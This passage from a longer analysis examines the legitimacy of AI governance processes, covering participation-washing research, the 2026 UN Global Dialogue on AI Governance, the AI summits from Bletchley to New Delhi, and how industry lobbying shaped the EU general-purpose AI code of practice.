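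There is even less evidence about people who are affected by a decision but did not take part. Lünich and Starke (2026), in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, reviewed surveys from many countries and found that affected groups often differ from the general public, so a national poll is not a reliable measure of their views. A survey of the Ethiopian platforms' members would also have missed the farmers who planted fodder without knowing that anyone represented them.

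### Who gains the legitimacy

The experiments measure trust in a delegation, a hearing or an international organisation, not whether a company becomes more trusted because it sits beside a charity. The company and the forum may even have opposite interests here, because including business seems to make a process slightly less credible, while a charity's presence may make the company more credible.

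Conveners have good reason to want a charity's endorsement. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) tested messages about five international organisations on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Their later book, *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), reports that messages from member governments and non-governmental organisations changed people's views more than messages from the organisations themselves. When a charity leaves publicly, as Access Now left the Partnership on AI, the forum loses an endorsement that it cannot easily replace with its own publicity.

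People may also accept a forum more readily if it only advises. In an experiment with about 4,100 Germans and Americans, reported in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) found that people had less confidence in international organisations with extensive authority over their member states. People may accept an advisory forum because it requires little of them, but that doesn't mean they agree to what its convener does next.

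Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a similar distinction for companies. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company uses its power, but not why it should have so much power over public speech. Even if its advice were good, a forum of outside experts convened by an AI company would have the same limit.

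### Participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people, advertises that it has done so, and keeps every important decision for itself. The organisation gains a reputation for inclusion from the time and knowledge those people give. Sloane and colleagues add that much participation in machine learning is work, such as labelling data, often done without recognition or fair pay.

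Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the aims official guidance sets for participation with what companies do. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them. The guidance recommends participation partly to shift decision-making power towards affected communities, but companies mainly involved people for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. The paper also cites a review of 80 academic projects, most of which gave participants no power over the core objectives.

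The survey is good evidence that participation rarely involves sharing power, though it relied on volunteers and so cannot be used to estimate how common each practice is across the industry. It is weaker evidence of washing, which also requires a misleading claim. A company that asks customers to test a menu and calls it testing has misled nobody. The charge of washing fits better when a convener describes a process as inclusive but records show that participants could not have changed the result. Humidtropics staff, for instance, took activities that suited donors and presented them as responses to the platforms' requests.

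### Whether people comply with decisions they think fair

Defenders of participation reply that even imperfect legitimacy has practical value. People who think a decision is fair will obey it with less policing, so a plan that wins acceptance through a forum may achieve more than a better plan that everyone resists. The farmers in Fogera showed such resistance when they pulled up the fodder.

Much of the argument rests on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler asked Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more. Abiri uses this research to argue that AI governance needs public recognition as well as good performance. Lundgren and Tallberg also cite Tyler when they link public preferences to compliance, but neither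 they nor Abiri tests the link for AI.

Tyler's finding is an association between people's own reports, and it may arise because law-abiding people think better of the police. The finding also concerns individuals, whereas most AI rules apply to companies, which have lawyers, competitors and shareholders. A company may comply because it fears a fine, or break a rule it considers fair because a rival has already broken it.

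Treaties provide some evidence of what governments do, rather than what people report. In data on 154 countries and 178 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2011, countries were more likely to ratify agreements that gave non-state groups greater access to meetings. But countries can ratify a treaty without obeying it, and governments that already want a treaty to succeed may also be more willing to open its meetings.

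The practical argument applies equally well to a bad plan. If the institute in the invented maize district persuades farmers that its seed scheme was their idea, they may plant the seed carefully but still have no water.

### Earned and borrowed legitimacy

A forum borrows legitimacy when people accept its decisions because they wrongly believe that participants influenced them. It earns legitimacy when people know what the participants changed and accept the decisions partly for that reason. An experiment could separate the two by describing the same seed plan to three randomly chosen groups:

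- Group A reads only the plan.
- Group B also learns that farmers took part.
- Group C learns that farmers took part and that their input changed nothing.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of each group that accept the plan. If *b* is higher than *a*, the proportion of the gain that survives the truth is

(*c* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose that 40% of group A, 60% of group B and 45% of group C accept the plan. Participation appears to add 20 percentage points when group B is compared with group A, but group C keeps only five of those points, or a quarter. If group C's figure were 30%, the convener would have won more acceptance by not mentioning the farmers. Lünich and Starke warn of this kind of backlash against superficial involvement. The plan must be identical in every version, because Arnesen's results suggest that a better outcome would raise acceptance by itself.

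An experiment suggests that some of the gain from taking part would remain even if participants could not change the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change anything, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

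People evidently value being heard for its own sake, and a convener who openly offers only a hearing does not deceive them. Participants can therefore accept a forum's decisions even when they know they had no influence, so even a good result in the three-group experiment could not replace the before-and-after comparison. The participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* wanted to see who had voted and how, and to read why a proposal had passed or failed. Most of the people in these experiments had only a researcher's short description to rely on.

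## What have the UN Dialogue and the AI summits decided?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its organisers published a draft programme, transcripts and a summary, and many participants published the requests they had made beforehand, so nobody has to rely on a short description of the meeting.

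Attendance figures for the UN Dialogue differ. One of its two chairs said at the closing ceremony that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states had registered, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The figures probably differ partly because some people registered but did not attend.

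### Who chose the themes

States did most of this a year ahead. In August 2025 they adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as the text is titled, lists seven subjects for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity between countries;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
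- the compatibility of different approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The resolution left the choice of main topics to two Co-Chairs. The President of the General Assembly appoints them, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. For 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They began consultations in January. On 18 March they asked for written views on the themes and structure, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). On 1 April they published the *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, which sorted the seven subjects into four clusters without adding or dropping any.

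Many submissions arrived after that. In theirs, an Indian university research centre and the Global Network Initiative remarked that the draft had appeared after the consultation form (CCG and GNI, 2026). The Co-Chairs later reworded two cluster titles, bringing both closer to the wording that states had already agreed. For instance, "responsible and interoperable approaches" to safe AI became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches".

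Stakeholders may have had more influence earlier. The Co-Chairs wrote that their draft drew on informal consultations, and the UN also consulted outside groups while states negotiated the resolution. Only the drafts of the resolution could show whether those groups got any of the seven subjects included.

The resolution also limited the Dialogue to non-military AI. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the meeting for largely leaving out war and domestic surveillance. States had excluded war from the agenda in advance, much as Bachrach and Baratz described, but they had not excluded domestic surveillance, which fits easily under human rights.

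### What participants wanted beforehand

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. According to the UN's launch text, which IT-Online published, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means giving countries the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

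These rankings are good evidence of what people preferred among the options in front of them. The form listed the resolution's seven subjects and asked respondents to explain their selection, so nobody could put an eighth subject at the top. A separate question asked what would make the Dialogue a success, and here the answers ranged more widely:

- The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable.
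- CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments.

Thirty-two civil society organisations had already asked the Co-Chairs, in a letter dated 16 April, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for sessions in which governments and others could respond to one another, with at least half the time for non-governmental participants. They also wanted the UN to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with each side's contributions.

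### Who could speak, and for how long

The draft programme and the final timetable, which appears in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, show what happened to the request for time.

| Type of session | Draft, 1 April | Final timetable |
|---|---|---|
| **Statements by governments** | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| **Multi-stakeholder plenary** | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| **Closing plenaries for governments and stakeholders together** | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
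| **Discussion of other AI governance initiatives** | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| **Thematic discussions, two at a time** | 4 hours | 5 hours |

After the 32 organisations wrote, governments gained an hour to themselves in the main hall and the mixed plenaries lost half their time. An extra hour of thematic discussions partly made up for this. A government and a stakeholder co-chaired each discussion, and the UN invited applications for these posts in May.

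Other participants could hold side events or sign up in advance to speak in a thematic discussion. They could follow the government statements but could not reply during that part of the programme. They had to represent an accredited organisation.

Each government had little time to speak. The UN's transcript of the first day, *Setting the Scene*, records a limit of three minutes per state, or five for leaders and those speaking for a group of states, after which the microphones switched off automatically. Libya's head of state, Mohamed Menfi, announced five principles but had named only three when his turn ended. Three and a half hours has room for at most 70 three-minute statements, and at least 163 countries sent delegations.

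In its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University, had warned in January against two days of "scripted national statements". The programme as planned avoided this, but towards the end of the last mixed plenary, which the organisers had billed as a moderated exchange, speakers were giving prepared remarks one after another. They included Chile's science minister, the head of a non-profit AI developer and a Russian deputy minister. In her closing speech, López said she hoped for more time to hear all the speakers.

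### What the summary contains

The Co-Chairs released their summary on 8 September. It runs to 18 pages, according to NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). A chairs' summary is an account of a meeting by the people who ran it. States do not negotiate it line by line or sign it, so they can ignore it without legal consequences. The lack of negotiation also lets the chairs record a view that a single government would have struck out of a negotiated text.

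*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four "areas of emerging convergence" from the summary. First, AI holds promise for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks. Second, persistent divides between countries call for investment, cooperation and capacity-building. Third, human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a useful place to meet.

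| Priority | Who pressed for it | In the resolution's seven subjects? | In the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity-building** | Governments, as their first choice | Yes | Yes, as most of the second area |
| **Safety** | Most other groups, as their first choice | Yes | Only as risks to weigh and harms to children |
| **Agreed red lines** | Global South Alliance and others | No | No |
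| **Protecting children** | The UN Secretary-General and others | No | Yes, within the third area |

The four areas reflect the governments' first choice far better than everyone else's. This doesn't prove that the Co-Chairs favoured governments, because a list of areas of agreement leaves out whatever any large group disputes, and safety rules for advanced AI are more contentious than training and computing power. Elsewhere in the summary, the Co-Chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

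Red lines are the clearest example of a request that failed. On 31 July, while the Co-Chairs were still writing their summary, five civil society coalitions published the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) through the Global Network Initiative. They asked for the summary to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance, and to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had also spoken of red lines at the opening, but none of the four areas contains a ban or a precautionary rule.

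Child protection features in the Dialogue's output, although neither the resolution's seven subjects nor the cluster titles mention children. It is hard to say who was responsible. In his opening speech, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge for AI companies. The Dialogue's scientific advisers described harms to children, and several governments and charities also raised the subject. The G7 group of rich democracies had also taken up child safety that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widing US-China divide*.

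Other apparent results predated the meeting. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue, but the resolution had already scheduled a second meeting for 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing governance initiatives, as an outcome of the meeting, but the Co-Chairs had already used that phrase as a session title in their April draft.

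The convergence on human rights is also weaker than it looks. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares governments' written statements. Those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay appeal to human rights law. The statements of Japan and Türkiye don't mention human rights, nor does the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. A government may leave a subject out of a three-minute speech without opposing it, and all these states had accepted human rights as one of the seven subjects in 2025. The summary therefore mostly restates that earlier agreement.

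It is too early to judge what anyone will fund or enact as a result. Much of what speakers presented in Geneva had begun elsewhere. An online catalogue of the UN's AI projects, for example, had opened the previous December.

### The scientific panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Candidates apply through an open call with published criteria and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, considering expertise, region, gender and states' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

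More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel, whose term began in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

This procedure is much more open than the one used to select the Food Systems Summit's scientific group, which Canfield and colleagues could not reconstruct. The Secretary-General still has considerable control, because the Assembly receives 40 names for 40 places, a take-it-or-leave-it choice like the one in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

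The panel's report could not have shaped the themes, because the Co-Chairs had drafted the clusters about three months before a preliminary version came out. The panel's members first met in February, spent about six weeks writing, and published that version a week before the Dialogue. The resolution also requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told delegates that the panel made no specific policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' job.

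The panel's report did influence what people talked about. The final programme moved the panel's presentation from after the first government statements to before them, so ministers heard the evidence first. Guterres built much of his speech on the report's warnings, and Tammsaar repeated them at the close. Ressa explained that the members had included only findings on which all 40 agreed, which made the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That would make it hard for a government to dismiss as alarmist, but less useful to one that wanted guidance on what to do first.

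### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside an annual UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue and the panel. NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

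So the UN process includes something close to priority-setting, but governments will do it among themselves. The new Co-Chairs must consider the Geneva summary and contributions from other stakeholders, who have no vote. The summary matters more than its legal status suggests, because a subject missing from it will be harder to bring back. NYU CIC wants the panel's work to guide the consultations. The panel has begun publishing short thematic briefs, and this time its evidence could arrive before the Co-Chairs choose their topics.

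### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are a separate series. A national government convenes each one and chooses its theme, and no permanent secretariat or founding resolution limits that choice.

| Summit | Host's emphasis | Main declaration | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | The United States and China both signed |
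| **Seoul, May 2024** | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for a ministers' statement | China did not join the ministers' statement |
| **Paris, February 2025** | "Action", including jobs, culture and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | "Impact", meaning development and access | More than 80 countries | The United States and China both signed |

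The British government kept the first summit small and invitation-only. The Bletchley Declaration warned of serious harm from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and committed its signatories to keep studying the risks together. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies discussed testing models before release. China had signed the declaration but was not in that group. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and called it "a missed opportunity".

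The Seoul summit's declaration kept safety in its title but added innovation and inclusivity. The summit's most specific outcome was a promise by sixteen AI developers, including one from China, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, though not all did so on time.

In Paris, safety became part of one of five themes. France had chosen the themes in 2024, before the Trump administration took office, so the change of government in Washington can't explain them. India co-chaired the summit, and China signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government declined for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.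 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity because he thought it had neglected the risks. The campaigners in 2023 had used the same phrase about a summit that they thought focused on the wrong risks.

In New Delhi, the theme moved to what AI could do for poorer countries. MAP-AI, a project that brings outside groups into AI negotiations, describes the focus as democratization, inclusivity and access. The declaration was voluntary and general enough for both the United States and China to accept. A government could evidently sign it without changing its position, since Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

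The summits' themes closely followed their hosts' priorities. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment and public-interest projects, and India wanted wider access. Four summits are too few to separate the hosts' influence from other changes in those years, but the order of events suggests that conveners, more than participants, chose the subject each time. The growing list of signatories fits Kruuse and colleagues' warning about wide membership, since the text that the most governments signed required little of them.

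Some summit decisions stayed in effect after later hosts chose other themes. The Bletchley governments commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio, and new editions came out before the Paris and New Delhi summits even though neither put safety first. In Paris, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership to build public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. Its chief executive, the non-profit head who spoke in the last plenary in Geneva, announced there that an open-source chatbot would launch that week. Unlike the declarations, both projects had a budget and somebody in charge.

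Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Whether civil society gained influence

More groups now get in than at Bletchley, but the 2026 assessments mostly agree that this has not given them much say. After the Geneva Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner gathered campaigners, academics, companies and officials to review it. The resulting report concludes that AI diplomacy has created places to talk but has not moved "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities. It adds that such processes have not kept their promise to be open about how stakeholders' input shapes the outcome. In the read-out report, the five coalitions thanked the Co-Chairs for their care but found few opportunities to engage governments directly and too few women's and Indigenous voices.

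These reviewers want more influence for groups like their own, and they wrote before the summary came out. Still, the timetable and the four areas of convergence support them. The UN did count the submissions by theme and publish a ranking, but the people who proposed red lines can't learn from it whether anyone considered the idea, or why it failed.

Aneja and Gupta also see a gain in concerns about concentrated corporate power and environmental damage reaching a high-level meeting of governments, after grassroots groups had raised them for years. But they doubt that discussing these concerns again will help much, since researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms. Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to change the Dialogue's priorities, along with mandatory disclosures by companies.

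### The case for a forum that includes everyone

Defenders of the Dialogue judge it by which countries it brings in. The G7 and the OECD discuss AI among mostly rich members, and only 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. A government that buys its AI from abroad and cannot test it has different worries from one whose companies build it. In Geneva, governments as a group put the buyers' worries first. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI, together with the capacity to set conditions on it, was the only recurring theme in the statements that could produce real commitments. Ressa told the ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, and that this was "not a failure of will".

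Chatham House argues that although the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, other countries could use it to strengthen their position together. Costa Rica proposed reaching a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A small developer could then prove its product safe once instead of repeating the process in every market. This work depends more on a common forum than on the power to punish, and it could go ahead while the largest powers disagree.

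NYU CIC accepts that including everyone makes agreement harder, and that the UN has so far secured only what everyone could accept. Aneja and Gupta object instead to the assumption that more AI is good for poorer countries. They point out that the Dialogue listed the themes of opportunities and capacity before safety and human rights, and that this order leaves aside who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. They also regard the near-absence of the United States as a serious loss because of its influence over the industry and other governments.

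The governments that ranked capacity-building first presumably want the technology, whatever outsiders think of its value, but they lack the money. Guterres told them that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global AI fund, but nobody has yet agreed to pay for one.

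## Who shaped the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI?

Governments and companies can ignore the summary of the Geneva Dialogue without consequence. They have more reason to care about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it obeys the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code between September 2024 and July 2025. The successive drafts are public, as are some of the participants' demands, so we can trace individual provisions from the first draft to the final version.

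### How the drafting worked

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the process, which was convened by the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. In July 2024 the office invited applications to take part, and it admitted every eligible applicant. Participants included model developers, firms that build products on the models, industry associations, authors and other rights holders, campaign groups and academics. After an online opening meeting on 30 September, they joined four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess the risks of the most powerful models, how to reduce those risks by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage them.

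Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and the participants only commented on it. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the criteria as expertise, experience, a balance of gender and geography, and independence, which ruled out financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, led the group on technical measures.

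A public consultation received 427 submissions before drafting began. Participants and observers then sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft and less than three on the third. Nobody voted; the chairs decided which comments to accept, and the Commission and a board of national governments judged the result.

The AI Office also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the code was mainly for them to follow. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, and the chairs used the responses from it to write that draft. By then, other participants had attended the opening meeting and sent written contributions, but had not yet discussed a text with the chairs.

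### What the AI Act had left open

The AI Act had already settled which subjects the code would cover. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model falls under these stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

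No participant could legally add to these duties or remove any. But the Act did not specify exactly which risks developers must assess, whether outsiders must test a model, or how carefully developers must check data from others. The table shows how the drafts treated these three questions.

| | Risks that developers must always assess | Outside testing before release | Training data from third parties |
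|---|---|---|---|
| **First draft, November 2024** | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" |
| **Second draft, December 2024** | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Needed if the model may add new risk or the developer lacks expertise | Seek assurances from the supplier, or examine random samples |
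| **Third draft, March 2025** | Four, without discrimination | Needed, with fewer ways to opt out | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| **Final text, July 2025** | The same four, plus a search for others | Needed, with two exceptions | No commitment |

### Discrimination and manipulation

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the use of AI to speed up AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) merged the AI research risk into loss of control, which left five. It also listed "additional risks for consideration", such as invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and damage to the environment.

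Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, investigated the drafting. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), criticises the second draft for introducing this lower tier. However, the first draft had said only that developers "may identify" risks beyond the six. The second draft was stricter on this point because it committed developers to considering these additional risks.

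The third draft weakened the list by moving discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change, in identical wording, in papers sent to national governments. Developers now had to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected that developers would decide what was foreseeable. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter to the Commission, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern".

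The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, perhaps an industry association. It does not prove that their papers caused the change. The chairs had said in December that they were choosing risks partly by whether a developer could assess them in the model itself, and discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model. Even so, the change closely matched the companies' request and came soon after it, while campaigners wanted the opposite.

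The underlying disagreement was about who should be responsible. Developers argued that the Act already regulates products built on their models, and that the firm deploying a model knows its purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine, for which regulators set safety standards instead of relying only on checks of each vehicle. The comparison is persuasive for a flaw that a model passes on to thousands of products, such as a tendency to rate some groups of job applicants lower, but less persuasive when harm comes from how one firm chooses to use the model.

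The developers did not get everything they wanted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the chairs to demote harmful manipulation too, for the same reason, that manipulation depends on the finished product. It added that the Act already bans some manipulative techniques. But manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks in the safety chapter of the European Commission's final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they can't ignore discrimination altogether, but they have much more freedom to conclude that their models pose no such risk.

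### Testing by outsiders

Developers asked for external testing to be voluntary and lost. They had a good legal argument, because the Act's preamble allows a developer to test a model internally or externally, as appropriate. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the first draft of the code went further by calling for independent tests before release.

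The chairs explained in the second draft how they had handled the replies. Developers said there were few qualified assessors, that the tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which no company could release a model without an assessor's permission. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. Some people thought the first draft was too weak, and others thought the commitment should be entirely voluntary.

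The chairs then wrote a compromise. A developer would need outside assessors unless it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, and had both the expertise and the information to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. To address the fear of pre-approval, the chairs also made clear that a developer could reject the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

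Industry continued to object to mandatory outside assessment. The unsigned paper on the third draft said the code should encourage such assessment rather than require it, because the science of testing was immature and a mandate would use up scarce safety staff. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, by the British law firm Slaughter and May, reports that technology industry bodies called the requirement burdensome. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, welcomed the third draft for making it harder for developers to exempt themselves, although it thought the draft as a whole had weakened the safeguards and narrowed the range of risks.

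The final text still requires a developer to have independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search. These exceptions may turn out to be wide, since many new models resemble older ones and qualified evaluators are scarce. Even so, the code requires more than developers wanted, since they had asked for independent testing to be optional.

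*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) says that industry participation "diluted" the code "at each stage" until protections for human rights were optional. The paper is a study of how AI companies influence regulators. It mentions the code only in passing and cites another work for the claim. The claim fits the code's treatment of discrimination between the second and third drafts fairly well, but it doesn't fit the treatment of external testing.

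### Copyright

A non-profit representative anonymously told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted the copyright rules more than they resisted external testing. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

EU law allows companies to copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not reserved that use. A website can signal a reservation through a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web data automatically, should not visit. From the first draft onwards, the code required developers to use crawlers that follow this file. It was harder to decide what developers should do about data that others had collected.

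Suppose a company obtains a collection of news articles that someone else scraped from the web. Under the second draft, the company had to ask the supplier for assurances that the collection complied with copyright law, and make a reasonable effort to check that they were plausible. If the assurances were inadequate, it had to examine random samples. Under the third draft, it could look at the supplier's website or ask the supplier whether its crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. EANA, an alliance of European news agencies, said that this made "any meaningful due diligence moot". The final text drops the commitment, as Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code* reports.

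Industry had requested this. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another unsigned paper from the German register, asked the chairs to remove this measure and a second one that required developers to make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to copyrighted works. It argued that the two measures would force companies to prove their innocence. Google and Microsoft argued the same in their own papers.

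The measure on lawful access also disappeared, but not only because of industry. Peukert and Castets-Renard, who led the work on copyright, replaced it in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with a commitment not to get around paywalls and similar barriers. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, had thought the earlier measure one of the draft's most problematic points, and called the replacement a significant improvement in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025). Civil society was therefore divided on copyright, and a change that suited Google could also suit people who want knowledge to circulate freely.

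Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the retreat in one place. It reports that a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a promise of reasonable efforts. The third draft kept that prohibition, with an exemption for models released under a free and open-source licence. It weakened a separate commitment on models that memorise and reproduce works, from "best efforts to prevent" this in the second draft to "reasonable efforts to mitigate" it. The second draft also committed companies to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, while the third only encouraged them to do so.

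Slaughter and May found that, after earlier setbacks, rights holders benefited from many of the changes between the third draft and the final text. For example, the final version of the copyright chapter asks developers for technical safeguards to prevent infringing output. But it does not give authors the title-by-title record of works used in training that the European Writers' Council most wanted. The council argued that without this record, authors cannot complain effectively or check that companies have respected their opt-outs.

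### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in drafting the code. They based this on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on lobbying papers, including confidential ones from Google and Microsoft.

About 350 organisations reportedly had no access to the developers' workshops. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Everyone else met the chairs in large online sessions. Participants there submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote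 down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up to find allies.

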